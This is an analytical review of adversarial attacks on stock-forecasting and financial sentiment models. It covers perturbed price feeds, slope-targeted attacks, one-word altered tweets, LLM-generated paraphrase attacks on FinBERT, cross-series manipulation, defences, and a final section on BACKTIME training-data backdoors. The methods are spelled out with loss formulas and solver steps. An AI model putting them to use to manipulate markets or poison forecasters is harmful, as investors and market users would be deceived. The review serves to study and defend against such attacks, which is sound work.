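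Nehemya and colleagues also argue that attacks through the order book work only on thinly traded stocks, because a heavily traded stock's order book may change completely before the attacker's orders arrive. In Goldblum and colleagues' simulation, however, the hardest stock to attack was Nvidia, which had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume. But the simulation places every order at exactly the planned moment, so it can't measure how much a delay would matter.

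An attacker altering the data feed would have to send two versions of the same price, because the perturbation changes each price according to its position among the 25 used in a forecast. A price that arrives at 10:25 is the latest in the forecast made then and the second-latest in the forecast a minute later. Nehemya and colleagues tested separate 25-minute samples, where this conflict doesn't arise. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) identifies the same weakness in forecasting attacks generally, because they calculate the changes for each input independently. A program that kept the prices it had already received could check for such contradictions.

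### Defences against an edited feed

Nehemya and colleagues tested two defenses against their attack and proposed a third. They first trained detectors to recognize altered data, using the exact perturbation from the attack to make the task easier. A simple detector that compared each input with similar known examples failed. A neural network caught more of the altered inputs but also flagged many genuine ones. Both detectors got worse over the following weeks. Detecting abnormal price movements requires a model of normal ones, which is nearly as hard to build as a price forecast.

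The researchers then retrained the forecasting model on a mix of genuine and altered data. When 40 percent of the retraining data was altered, the share of "up" predictions under attack dropped from over 90 percent to about 70 percent. The model's accuracy on genuine data also fell, from almost 70 percent to a little under 60 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent on both measures, so few traders would accept a defence that removed roughly half of the attack's effect but also half of the model's advantage over guessing.

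They proposed buying the same data from several brokers and discarding any price that doesn't match. They worried about the cost and about harmless mismatches from delays and errors, which could easily be as large as 0.02 percent. These problems seem manageable for an investment firm, and a regulator could compare the data afterwards, when speed doesn't matter. Comparing brokers is probably the best defence against an edited feed, but it is useless against an attacker who places real orders, because every broker would report the same data.

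### Changing the slope of a forecast

A wrong forecast does not necessarily help an attacker. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) tried to change a forecast's trend, on the grounds that someone deciding whether to buy a stock cares most about where the price seems to be heading. The attacked model was N-HiTS, a neural network that processes price histories at several time scales. Luszczynski trained it on 360 stocks from the S&P 500 to forecast 20 days of prices from the previous 100.

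Two versions of the attack define the trend differently. The General Slope Attack uses the slope of a straight line from the first forecast price to the last. The Least-Squares Slope Attack uses the slope of the line that best fits all of them. To push the slope m upward or downward, the program minimizes

loss = c · exp(−t · d · m)

where t is +1 for up and −1 for down, and c and d are positive constants. With t = +1 the loss shrinks as the slope rises, so the program keeps adjusting the past prices in whichever direction makes the forecast steeper. It has white-box access, and no day's price may change by more than a set amount.

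With that limit at 2 percent of the stock's median price, the General Slope Attack could double the average slope from 0.034 to 0.068 or flatten it to just below zero. The Least-Squares version could raise its own measure of slope from 0.022 to 0.050 or turn it slightly negative. Even with a limit of 0.5 percent, the first-to-last slope became 30 percent steeper. The General Slope Attack raised the average forecasting error only slightly, from 2.15 to 2.26, so a user who checked just the error might notice nothing. A standard attack designed to maximize the error raised it to 3.38 but left the trend almost unchanged.

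These slopes cover 200 days of forecasts, which Luszczynski produced by averaging overlapping 20-day predictions. An investor would normally act on the latest 20-day forecast, and the doubling doesn't show how much the attack would change that forecast. The attack also rewrites 300 days of prices at once, which an intruder could do to a stored file but not to prices as they arrive.

Luszczynski then trained a small neural network to tell altered price histories from real ones. It was right 52 percent of the time for the General Slope Attack and 56 percent for the Least-Squares version, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was right 93 percent of the time on price histories that another network had generated from scratch to raise the forecast. Those were easy to recognize because they all had much the same shape, an early rise and then a steep fall.

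The poor result for the slope attacks shows that one small detector can't find the changes from the prices alone. Anyone who compared the file with published closing prices would find them immediately, because a 2 percent difference is far too big to be a rounding error.

Luszczynski suggests that malware could carry out the attack by altering the software that runs the model. Checking the files against a digital fingerprint from the developer would reveal an outsider's changes, but not a dishonest developer's. An intruder with that much access could also replace the forecast directly, which would be simpler than calculating which past prices to change.

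### Training a model on altered data

The retraining that Nehemya and colleagues tried is a form of adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples. At each step of training, the developer finds a small change that would make the model's answer worse, then teaches the model to give the right answer anyway. In its basic form the model minimizes

total loss = loss on original data + β × loss on altered data

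where β sets how much the altered data counts. Finding a new harmful change at every step takes extra computing time. It can also cost accuracy, because a model that learns to ignore small price movements loses whatever real information they contained. Luszczynski considered the method impractical for N-HiTS, since it would have meant creating a separate file for every 100-day stretch of data, and did not test it. Later work on attacks through other series uses variants of this training along with smoothing.

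The best-known use of adversarial training on stock forecasts was meant to make predictions more accurate, not to defend against attackers. In *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training* (2019), Feng, Chen and colleagues reasoned that a closing price is partly chance, so a good model should make the same prediction if the price had been slightly different. Calculating harmful changes to the prices themselves was too slow, so they altered the numbers in the model's last internal layer.

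Accuracy rose from 54.9 to 57.2 percent on a set of 88 heavily traded stocks, and from 51.9 to 53.1 percent on another set of 50. Random changes raised accuracy less, to 55.1 and 52.4 percent. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) similarly used an artificial opponent to prepare a market-making program for conditions its designers had misjudged.

Adversarial training improved accuracy for Feng and colleagues but reduced it for Nehemya and colleagues, most likely because the two groups trained on very different perturbations. Feng and colleagues tuned the size of theirs to get the best predictions and calculated new ones throughout training. Nehemya and colleagues used one fixed perturbation, strong enough to make the model predict "up" almost every time, and applied it to as much as 40 percent of the retraining data.

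Feng and colleagues tested whether their model was harder to fool. Under attack, the ordinary version's accuracy fell more than four times as much as their model's. But they again altered the internal layer, and no set of prices, edited or real, may be able to produce those altered values.

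## 2022: changing one word in a tweet

An attack through text is harder to calculate than one through prices, because a price can change by a hundredth of a percent, but altered text must still consist of real words. In 2022, Xie and colleagues found a way to search for harmful changes to text and used it to replace a single word in a tweet.

The attacker in Xie and colleagues' study has an ordinary Twitter account and can't edit other people's tweets, but can quote a tweet and post a nearly identical version with it. Because the copy mentions the same stock, a forecasting model that collected the original will probably collect the copy too and use both as input. Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the price data, because it comes from public records.

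In the researchers' main example, a tweet reports that the mining company BHP is splitting off its non-core assets and that details should be "filled in" on Tuesday. They made a copy of the tweet with "exercised" in place of "filled". The altered tweet makes little sense, but adding it to the input changed the model's forecast for BHP from up to down.

### Choosing the tweet, the word and the replacement

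The attacker has to choose which tweet to copy, which word to change and what to replace it with. The possible replacements are the words whose GloVe vectors are closest to the original's. A word's GloVe vector is a list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar vectors are often synonyms, but some only appear in similar contexts. "Exercised" may have been close to "filled" because traders fill orders and exercise options.

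Xie and colleagues write each choice as a set of switches that are either 0 or 1. The switch mᵢ is 1 if the attacker copies tweet i, zᵢⱼ is 1 if word j of that tweet changes, and uᵢⱼₖ is 1 if candidate k replaces it. The problem is then to

minimize L(m, z, u), subject to Σᵢ mᵢ ≤ b_s, Σⱼ zᵢⱼ ≤ b_w and Σₖ uᵢⱼₖ = 1

L is the attack loss, which gets smaller as the model's answer gets worse. The tweet budget b_s limits how many tweets the attacker can copy, and the word budget b_w limits how many words can change in each. The last condition gives each changed word exactly one replacement. The attacker can add tweets only to the current day, since nobody can backdate a tweet.

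If an attack is limited to very few word changes, a computer could try every option. Ten tweets of 15 words, with ten possible replacements per word, give 1,500 ways to change one word but about five billion ways to change two words in each of two tweets.

To avoid trying them all, Xie and colleagues let the switches take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. The program can then calculate which way to move each switch to make the forecast worse, as in the panda example. For the replacement word, it gives every candidate a score and turns the scores into weights:

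ûₖ = exp(uₖ) / Σₗ exp(uₗ)

If three candidates all score 0, each has a weight of one third. If one candidate's score rises to 2, its weight becomes 79 percent. During the search the model receives a weighted blend of the candidates. This blend isn't a real word, so at the end the program keeps the candidate with the largest weight.

Blending doesn't work for the other two choices, because blending all the words in a tweet would produce one meaningless word, and blending several tweets would produce one meaningless tweet. Xie and colleagues therefore wrote two solvers that handle these choices differently.

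The joint optimization solver adjusts all three sets of switches at once. During the search it adds a copy of every tweet from that day, and at the end it keeps only the tweets with the highest values of m. The alternating greedy solver adjusts the switches in turn. It tries out tweets and words, keeps the ones that increase the model's error most, and uses the blend only to pick the replacement. This takes more computing when there are many tweets. The joint solver needed only about four rounds, after which the success rate stopped rising and sometimes fell.

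### What one added tweet did

The experiments used 10,824 instances, each covering one stock on one day, for 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The researchers trained the models on 9,416 of these and kept 1,408 for testing. They left out days on which a stock rose by less than 0.55 percent or fell by less than 0.5 percent, because trading costs would make such small moves hard to profit from.

The attack targeted three models, StockNet, FinGRU and FinLSTM. StockNet, which Xu and Cohen published in 2018, combines tweets with past prices. FinGRU and FinLSTM are simpler networks that process the days in order. Both reuse the part of StockNet that turns tweets and prices into numbers, so the three models are not fully independent.

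None of these models is likely to be very accurate. *Predicting Stock Movement with BERTweet and Transformers* (Albada and Sonola, 2025) lists published results on the same dataset. Random guessing was right 50.9 percent of the time, StockNet 58.2 percent and the best model 60.5 percent.

Xie and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of originally correct predictions that the attack made wrong. The table shows this rate, in percent, when the attacker added one tweet with one word replaced or deleted. The random version, included for comparison, uses neither solver.

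| Model | Replace: random | Replace: joint | Replace: greedy | Delete: random | Delete: joint | Delete: greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockNet | 4.5 | 16.8 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 12.1 | 11.0 |
| FinGRU | 5.1 | 16.4 | 14.1 | 4.0 | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| FinLSTM | 11.9 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 11.9 | 12.1 | 11.6 |

Choosing the word carefully made a big difference for StockNet and FinGRU. For FinLSTM it made less difference, and none when the attacker deleted a word. FinLSTM's prediction seems to change fairly often when it gets another tweet of almost any kind. Xie and colleagues did not report results for adding an exact copy of a tweet, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from the changed word and how much from the repetition.

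The dataset also has only 57,533 tweets, or about 1.3 per stock per trading day, so one added tweet would nearly double the text for an average day. In Deza and colleagues' data, Hasbro alone had about 660 tweets a day. The success rates in the table could be much lower for a model given everything people post about a popular company.

A later experiment gives some idea of how many posts an attack might need. Tetik (2026), in *When bots mislead markets*, mixed simulated bot posts into a stream of 1,091 financial tweets and measured how far the overall sentiment shifted. The distortion became critical when negative bots supplied 20 percent of the posts, or when positive bots supplied 40 percent. For Hasbro, 20 percent would mean about 165 negative posts a day. The bots didn't search for the most damaging words, so an attack that did might need fewer posts. Tetik also found that a standard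 accuracy score, F1, stayed stable as the distortion grew, so a firm that checked only that score could miss the attack.

### Bigger budgets, and replacing instead of adding

Allowing more tweets and more changed words raised the success rate only slightly before it levelled off. Xie and colleagues concluded that changing one word in one tweet was the most efficient attack. This makes the attack easier to carry out, but the levelling off also suggests that the method could not overturn most of the models' correct predictions, even with more changes.

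The attack worked much better on StockNet when the altered tweet replaced the original than when it was added alongside it. To see why, suppose a model averages the sentiment scores of tweets, and the only tweet about a stock scores +1. Replacing it with an altered version that scores −1 changes the average to −1, while adding the altered version changes it only to 0. The actual models combine tweets in more complicated ways, but the original still counteracts the altered one.

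In most research on fooling language models, the attacker can rewrite the text directly. Rewriting someone else's tweet would require taking over their account, as in the Associated Press hack, or tampering with the data on its way to the model. High success rates in that research are therefore weak evidence that an outsider who can only add posts would succeed.

### What the attacker has to know

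Both solvers need white-box access, because they calculate how the model's error responds to each change. In IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, nevertheless said that to manipulate stock prices "you don't need access to an investor's model or data", and that a few hundred fake accounts would be enough. The experiments don't support this, because Xie and colleagues did not test whether a tweet designed for one model would fool another. Their paper leaves black-box attacks for future work.

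They may well be right that transfer is possible, at least between models as similar as these three. According to IBM Research, the team also thinks that investors probably don't use these academic models directly, but that the models they do use are similar enough to share the weakness. Xie and colleagues published their code and trained models, so firms could test for it. But firms have little reason to publish the results, especially if they find a weakness.

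Attacking only correct predictions makes the damage look larger than a real attacker could expect. Someone who wants a model to predict "down" can look for a stock where it predicts "up", but without knowing whether that prediction is right. Some of the predictions they flip will have been wrong, and flipping those helps the victim.

Suppose a model gets 58 out of 100 predictions right and an attack flips 17 percent of them. Accuracy falls to 48 percent. If the attack also flips 17 percent of the 42 wrong predictions, it corrects about seven of them, and accuracy falls only to 55 percent, a loss of three points instead of ten. The attacker has to post a new tweet for each prediction, so attacking every correct prediction in the test set would take roughly 800 tweets.

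### The simulated portfolio

To estimate the cost to an investor, Xie and colleagues simulated a portfolio that started with $10,000. The investor never bet on prices falling. Each day the investor divided the money equally among all the stocks that StockNet predicted would rise, held them for one day and sold them.

After about two years, the portfolio was worth 75 percent of its starting value without the attack and 43 percent with it. Deleting a word instead of replacing it cost the investor less, about 23 percent of the starting sum instead of 32. (IBM Research gives the final values as $7,000 and $3,800, which don't match the paper's percentages, but the difference is still $3,200.)

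The strategy lost a quarter of the money even without an attack, and few investors would keep using such a model for two years. The result doesn't show how much a profitable strategy would lose under attack. The comparison also has no portfolio under random changes, so some of the extra loss may have come from adding tweets of any kind.

If the simulation also attacked only correct predictions, each success either removed a rising stock from the portfolio or added a falling one, so the attack was almost certain to lose the investor money. A real attacker would sometimes spare the investor a bad purchase by changing a wrong prediction. The simulation also used recorded prices, which don't respond to the investor's orders, so it can't show that the tweets would have moved the market.

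### Would anyone notice?

Xie and colleagues say that their tweets are very likely to fool human readers and Twitter's content moderation, but they didn't test either claim. Their appendix contains only an analysis of vocabulary. They used a program that counts different types of words to compare the attack words with 15 genres of general writing and a collection of financial news sentences. The words their solvers chose were closer to financial writing than randomly chosen words were. This shows that the chosen words suited the subject, but not that they fit the sentences they were put into.

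The appendix also prints ten of the altered tweets, and several look strange. In one, "moment" becomes "playday", and in another "Mover" becomes "Shoulder". A third recommends "unsettled" stocks where the original recommended stocks to buy. A reader might reasonably take that as worse news, so the model's lower forecast may not have been an error. Eight of the ten tweets list several stocks, and many read like advertising, so a spam filter might discard both the originals and the altered copies.

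The best evidence on human readers comes from outside finance. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people a mix of original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-swapping programs. Participants thought a computer had altered 60.3 percent of the altered reviews and 21.4 percent of the originals. When they suspected a review, they found about 45 percent of the changed words.

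The changes often altered the meaning too. Participants gave altered reviews the intended positive or negative label 72 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for originals. A model has not made a mistake if it classifies a text differently after a change that also leads people to read it differently.

These participants knew that some texts had been altered, while someone scrolling through Twitter isn't looking for swapped words. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that suspicion grew with the number of changed words, so a single change should be among the harder ones to spot. But a quote tweet shows the original next to the copy, which makes the difference easier to see. The bigger problem for a defender is that people may never look at the tweets fed to a model.

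A program could compare each quote tweet with the tweet it quotes and discard near-copies before they reach the model. This would probably stop the original attack while losing little information, because a near-copy adds hardly any. Xie and colleagues did not test such a filter. An attacker could respond by rewriting the whole tweet, which became much easier once good language models were widely available.

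### From synonyms to whole sentences

In *Sentiment spin*, Leippold (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to reword financial sentences so that they would fool programs that judge tone by counting positive and negative words from a dictionary. This worked on nearly 99 percent of negative sentences. Leippold found that models such as BERT, which take a word's context into account, remained robust.

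That finding did not last long. Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, used a newer model, GPT-4o, to attack FinBERT, the sentiment model in Deza and colleagues' trading system, and a larger financial language model called FinGPT. According to a review of the published version by tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, GPT-4o wrote 25 paraphrases of each sentence. The method then scored each one by

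similarity to the original according to GPT-4o / similarity to the original according to the target model

A high score means that GPT-4o treats the two sentences as equivalent but the model under attack treats them as different. FinBERT's answer changed for 30 percent of sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of news sentences labelled by experts, and for 54 percent of financial news tweets. Some failures were easy to understand. FinBERT correctly classified news that a company had "narrowed" its loss, but classified a loss that "fell" as bad news.

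The review calls this a black-box attack because the attack doesn't calculate gradients, which show how each change would shift the model's answer. Leippold and Turetken call it white-box, which fits better because the attacker needs the target model's internal representation of each sentence.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, report a much higher success rate of 93.4 percent. The first of the two stages in their method, ChameleonAttack, searches for the string of words and word fragments that best produces the wrong answer when added to the end of a text. Like Xie and colleagues, they search using weighted blends of the possible choices. They gradually reduce each blend to a single fragment as the attack gets closer to its goal, because switching all at once to the fragment with the most weight often spoils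 the result.

The finished string is usually gibberish, so in the second stage another language model turns it into fluent text. With FinBERT on the Financial PhraseBank, the gibberish succeeded 93.1 percent of the time and the fluent version 92.5 percent. The average naturalness score rose from 1.3 to 4.5 out of 5. A language model gave these scores, so the paper's claim that human evaluators would not notice the attack remains untested.

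The attack also got past most defences in the tests. A filter that removes text a language model rates as improbable lowered the success rate from 92.5 to 88 percent, and a trained detector lowered it to 85 percent. Adversarial training lowered it the most, to 75 percent.

It is surprising that rewriting the string weakened the attack so little, because an attack that depends on an exact sequence of fragments should often fail when another program rewords it. One possible explanation is that the fluent text has its own tone. If someone adds a worried sentence to a report of rising profits, a model that no longer classifies the report as positive may be correct. Liu, Li and colleagues measured the similarity between the original and altered texts at 0.85 out of 1, but two texts on the same subject can score well while differing in tone. A change in tone might also help explain why their attack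 did so much better than that of Leippold and Turetken, who required each paraphrase to keep the original sentiment.

### Why 93 percent and 17 percent are not comparable

The 93.4 percent is the highest figure for any combination of model, dataset and label, and comes from FinBERT on positive news tweets. ChameleonAttack's lowest figure, 84.5 percent for a general language model called RoBERTa, is still far above any in Xie and colleagues' results. Most of the difference probably comes from what the attacker had to do in each study.

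In the main experiment in Liu, Li and colleagues' paper, the models label a text as positive, negative or neutral, or as bullish or bearish. The experiment doesn't involve stock prices, despite the paper's title. The attacker can add a whole passage to the text being judged, which an outsider can't do to someone else's tweet or news story. Xie and colleagues' attacker could change only one word, in a separate tweet, while the original stayed in the input. TextFooler, an older program that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded only 6 to 15 percent of the time on Liu, Li and colleagues' models, which is close to the 2022 results.

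The two studies also measure success differently. Xie and colleagues divided the number of flipped predictions by the number that had been correct, while Liu, Li and colleagues divided it by the total number of texts. For programs that analyze stocks with language models, Liu, Li and colleagues instead reported the drop in accuracy as the attack success rate. One of these programs, FinRobot, fell from 89.4 to 36.2 percent accuracy, a drop of 53.2 points. Dividing that drop by the original accuracy, which is closer to the 2022 measure, gives about 60 percent.

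*Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* reports a similar-looking success rate of 90.85 percent against FinBERT, but it counts an attack as successful when FinBERT keeps its original label, which is a failure by Xie and colleagues' measure. Language models picked suitable news sentences and reversed their meaning, for example by changing "profit" to "loss", while leaving the numbers and company names alone.

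A changed sentiment label also affects trades less directly than a changed price forecast does, because a trading system like Deza and colleagues' averages the sentiment of many tweets before making a forecast.

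## 2022 to 2023: changing one forecast by altering other series

The tweets in Xie and colleagues' attack mentioned the company whose forecast they changed. But when a model also uses other companies' share prices, an attacker may not need to produce any data about the target. Liu and colleagues showed how to calculate such an attack at the 2023 machine-learning conference ICLR. In a single sentence of their introduction, they describe an attacker who invests in a few other securities to change their prices, and claim that this is "arguably harder to detect" than false posts.

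### A forecast from four stocks

Suppose that a model forecasts tomorrow's return on stock A from today's returns on A and three related assets, B, C and D:

forecast = 0.10A + 0.40B + 0.25C + 0.05D

Today A is up 0.2 percent, B is down 0.1 percent, and C and D haven't moved. The forecast is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02 percent. The model's user buys A only if the forecast is above +0.15 percent, so the user does nothing.

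An attacker now pushes B up by 0.5 percentage points, to +0.4 percent. The forecast becomes 0.02 + 0.16 = +0.18 percent, and the user buys A. If the attacker had pushed A up by 0.5 points instead, the forecast would have risen only to 0.07 − 0.04 = +0.03 percent.

B has four times A's weight in this model, so moving B's price changes the forecast of A four times as much as an equal move in A's own price. Moving B by half a point may cost far more or far less than moving A by the same amount. The attacker also has to know the weights, or at least guess that B's is large.

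### What the attacker has to solve

Liu and colleagues put all the past data into one table, x, with a row for each series and a column for each hour or day. The attacker adds a table of changes, δ. From the altered table the model produces a probability distribution for the future values, z. The attacker picks the part of the future to falsify, χ(z), such as the target's value 24 hours ahead, and a false value for it, t. The task is then to

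minimize ‖E[χ(z) | x + δ] − t‖²

which brings the average forecast as close as possible to the false value. There are three constraints:

- The target's own history stays as it is, so its row in δ is zero.
- At most κ other series change.
- No single value changes by more than η.

In the four-stock example, the target is A, κ is 1, η is 0.5 points and t is +0.18 percent.

To solve this, a program has to work out how each past value affects the average forecast. This is harder when the forecast is a distribution, because the model generates forecasts by random sampling. Liu and colleagues used a method from *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) that fixes the random draws in advance. Each sampled forecast can then be computed directly from the input, so the program can calculate how changing the input changes the forecast. The 2020 paper also considered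 stock manipulation, but its attacker altered the stock's own history by buying and then selling it.

The limit on the number of series is the hard part. With nine other series, there are only 126 ways to choose five, and a computer could try them all. With 500 other stocks, there are about 255 billion, so Liu and colleagues developed two shortcuts.

### The deterministic attack

The program starts with no changes. It calculates which way to move every past value to bring the forecast closer to t, moves each one slightly, limits the size of each change to η, and repeats until the changes settle. It does not enforce the other two constraints during this search. Then it adds up the absolute changes in each series, keeps the changes to the κ non-target series with the largest totals, and undoes the rest, including any changes to the target series.

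This method can miss its target, as the four-stock example shows. To reach +0.18 percent, the forecast has to rise by 0.20 points. The search moves each stock in proportion to its weight and ends with A up 0.085 points, B up 0.340, C up 0.213 and D up 0.043. With κ = 1, the program keeps only the change to B. That raises the forecast by 0.136 points, to about +0.12 percent, too low to trigger a purchase. The change to B was large enough only if A, C and D moved as well. Repeating the search with B alone would fix this, but the published algorithm stops after undoing the other changes.

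### The probabilistic attack

The other method leaves the choice of series partly to chance. For each series i, the program decides at random whether to alter it, with probability

r_i = κ · √γ_i / (√d · √(Σⱼ γⱼ))

where d is the number of series and the γ values are settings that the program learns. If it alters the series, it draws the changes from a normal distribution whose mean and spread it has also learned. Otherwise it leaves the series alone. It adjusts all of these settings together to bring the forecast close to t on average.

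So r_i is the chance that series i changes. One sentence in the paper calls it the chance of no change, but that contradicts the formula and the proof that follows from it.

With ten series, κ = 5 and equal γ values, every r_i is 0.5. The r_i add up to at most κ, so the attack alters at most κ series on average, but a single draw can alter more. In this example, about a quarter of draws would change six or more of the nine series that aren't the target. This limit is looser than the one on the deterministic attack.

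Liu and colleagues say the randomness makes the attack harder to detect because the altered series differ from one draw to the next. This seems plausible for a filter trained to monitor particular series, but they did not test either attack against a detector.

### What happened to the forecasts

The main experiments used DeepVAR, a neural network that forecasts several series together. Each model read ten series. For the electricity data, it used the last 96 hours to forecast the next 24, and the attacker tried to change the forecast of one customer's consumption in the final hour. The target was either half or double the original forecast, and the results give whichever caused the larger error. Both attacks had white-box access to the model.

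The error measure scores the whole distribution. For a true value x and a forecast q of the percentile α, it is

error = 2 · [α · max(x − q, 0) + (1 − α) · max(q − x, 0)] / |x|

If the true value is 100, a model that put the 90th percentile at 80 gets an error of 2 × 0.9 × 20 / 100 = 0.36. A model that put it at 120 gets 0.04, because a 90th percentile should lie above the true value 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues averaged this error over nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th.

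The table shows how much the attacks changed the error, in percent, for models without any defence.

| Data | Deterministic: 1 series | 3 series | 5 series | Probabilistic: 1 series | 3 series | 5 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | +20 | +60 | +102 | +50 | +149 | +214 |
| Road traffic | −4 | −6 | +21 | +6 | −3 | +19 |
| Taxi rides | +8 | +35 | +67 | +20 | +29 | +58 |
| Wikipedia page views | +48 | +68 | +159 | +86 | +133 | +205 |

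On electricity data, altering the histories of five other customers doubled the forecast error under the deterministic attack and tripled it under the probabilistic one. The effect of altering a single customer's history was much less certain. The error rose from 0.285 to 0.341, but the reported spreads around those figures were 0.17 and 0.21.

On traffic data, the deterministic attack slightly lowered the error when it altered one or three road lanes. The reported figure is the larger error from two attempts, one to raise the forecast and one to lower it, so altering this few lanes probably had hardly any effect, and the small drop may be chance. When Liu and colleagues instead attacked one lane's forecast for the next hour, the error rose by 6 percent with one altered lane and 38 percent with three. A forecast's vulnerability seems to depend a lot on which series and hour the attacker chooses.

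The probabilistic attack was stronger on the electricity and Wikipedia data, but not consistently on the other two datasets. Its 50 percent increase with κ = 1 is a little odd, because at that setting it alters at most one series on average, and with ten series the formula for r_i gives each at most a 32 percent chance of being altered. The attack's printed steps don't cap the changes at η, although its stated output is within that limit. If the program allowed larger changes, that could explain some of the attack's advantage.

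### How large the changes were

The limit η was half of the largest past value in the data, far more than the 0.02 to 0.03 percent by which the attack of Nehemya and colleagues changed share prices. If the highest price in the data were $100, the attacker could change the price at each of the 96 past time steps by up to $50. The limit would be less unrealistic for a model that reads returns. If the largest recent move was 4 percent, the attacker could shift each return by 2 percentage points, which would not stand out on one day but probably would on 96.

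The paper calls the attack imperceptible mainly because it alters few series. The paper also doesn't compare the calculated changes with random ones of the same size, so some of the damage may have come just from adding large errors to the data.

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on San Francisco road traffic, electricity consumption, New York taxi rides and Wikipedia page views, not share prices, and measured only forecasting error. They therefore did not test the stock attack they describe or whether anyone monitoring trades would catch it. Regulators have caught some people who manipulated one instrument through another, which is better evidence about detection than any forecasting experiment. These datasets also differ from a market because nobody trades against a false value.

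The attack is also harder to carry out through trades because it calculates new changes for each forecast, so it can require two different prices for B on the same day. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* describes this contradiction. Someone who edits a data file before each forecast can supply both prices, but a trader has to plan a single price path in advance that works for every forecast made from it.

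Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could succeed with less knowledge of the model. They used DeepAR, which reads only one series at a time, to design changes to electricity customer 5's history that would mislead the forecast for that customer. When they gave the altered history to DeepVAR, its error for customer 1 rose from 0.288 to 0.322. Changes designed on DeepVAR itself raised the error to 0.390, so the attack lost about two-thirds of its effect when designed without information on how DeepVAR linked the two customers. The researchers did not test transfer between two models that both read several series, which an attacker would need against a firm that keeps its model secret.

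### Smoothing and mini-max training

Liu and colleagues proposed two defences. One, randomized smoothing, adds different random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and averages the forecasts. The noise should partly mask a carefully calculated change to the input, reducing its effect on the forecast. In the experiments, the noise was typically 10 percent of each value, and the model had also trained on noisy data.

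Mini-max training is adversarial training in which the simulated attack is trained too. The developer alternates between adjusting a probabilistic attack to cause larger errors in the current model and training the model to give a high probability to the true future values despite that attack. The simulated attack may alter any of the series, because the developer doesn't know which ones a real attacker will target.

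The table gives the forecasting errors with and without these defences. Lower is better.

| Data and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, no attack | 0.285 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Electricity, deterministic, all other series | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Electricity, probabilistic, one series | 0.436 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| Electricity, probabilistic, all other series | 1.032 | 0.892 | 0.647 |
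| Traffic, no attack | 0.228 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, deterministic, all other series | 0.464 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Wikipedia, no attack | 0.165 | 0.080 | 0.233 |
| Wikipedia, deterministic, all other series | 0.628 | 0.445 | 0.219 |

Mini-max training worked very well on traffic data, where the strongest deterministic attack raised the error by only 0.013, compared with 0.235 for the undefended model. It gave almost no protection on electricity data, where the attack added 0.535 to the error of the mini-max model and 0.543 to that of the undefended model. The mini-max model still had a lower error under attack because it was more accurate to begin with.

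Both defences produced a larger error than no defence against the probabilistic attack on one electricity series. Mini-max training also made the Wikipedia forecasts worse even when there was no attack.

Whether a defence appears to help can even depend on the error measure. When the deterministic attack altered five electricity series, mini-max training lowered the error on the table's measure from 0.577 to 0.527 but raised the average percentage error from 75 to 96 percent. Percentage errors give more weight to hours when a customer uses little power, and the defended model may have done badly in those hours. On Informer, a model that forecasts single values instead of distributions, mini-max training raised the squared error under the strongest attack from 1.31 to 2.18, while smoothing lowered it to 0.81. A firm would have to test these defences on its own model, using the error measure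 that matters for its trades.

Smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let G(r) be the smoothed model's probability that the future value is at most r, and let G_δ(r) be the same probability after an attack. Liu and colleagues prove that, for every r,

|G(r) − G_δ(r)| ≤ (√d / σ) · ‖δ‖

where σ is the size of the noise and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1 anyway, so the guarantee rules nothing out once ‖δ‖ exceeds σ/√d. With ten series and σ = 0.1, that happens at 0.032. Changing each of one series' 96 past values by 0.0033 is enough to pass it. The traffic data run from 0 to 1, so an attacker allowed to change values by half of the largest one could probably pass it by altering a single hour.

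The overlap between two normal distributions gives a tighter bound, which replaces the right-hand side with 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This bound is always below 1, but it is 0.99 if the attacker changes each of the 96 values by 0.05, so it would hardly help against attacks as large as those in the experiments. The guarantee also assumes noise of the same size for every value, while the tested version scaled the noise in proportion to each value.

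A cruder defence is to limit the weight given to any one related asset. In the four-stock example, if no weight could exceed 0.25, raising B to +0.4 percent would lift the forecast only to 0.02 + 0.10 = +0.12 percent, and the user would not buy. The limit would also discard some of the real information about A in B's price. Liu and colleagues did not test such a limit.

### Planting a pattern in the training data

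An attacker who can alter the training data may be able to plant a weakness, called a backdoor, in the model. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents such an attack on models that forecast many series. The trained model works normally until its input contains a certain trigger, and then it produces a forecast the attacker chose.

The researchers first trained an ordinary model and found the moments it forecast worst, because models learned backdoors most easily there. They overwrote four values with a trigger, and the next seven with the pattern they wanted the model to predict, at 3 percent of the time steps and in 30 percent of the series. A neural network designed the triggers. They alternated between training this network and training a stand-in forecasting model, so that the triggers improved as the stand-in learned from the poisoned data.

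On one road-traffic dataset, the triggered forecasts differed from the attacker's pattern by an average of 17.5, compared with 35.6 for models trained on clean data. The error on normal inputs rose only from 17.3 to 18.2, so a developer checking accuracy would have seen little wrong. Two anomaly detectors did little better than guessing at finding the altered stretches.

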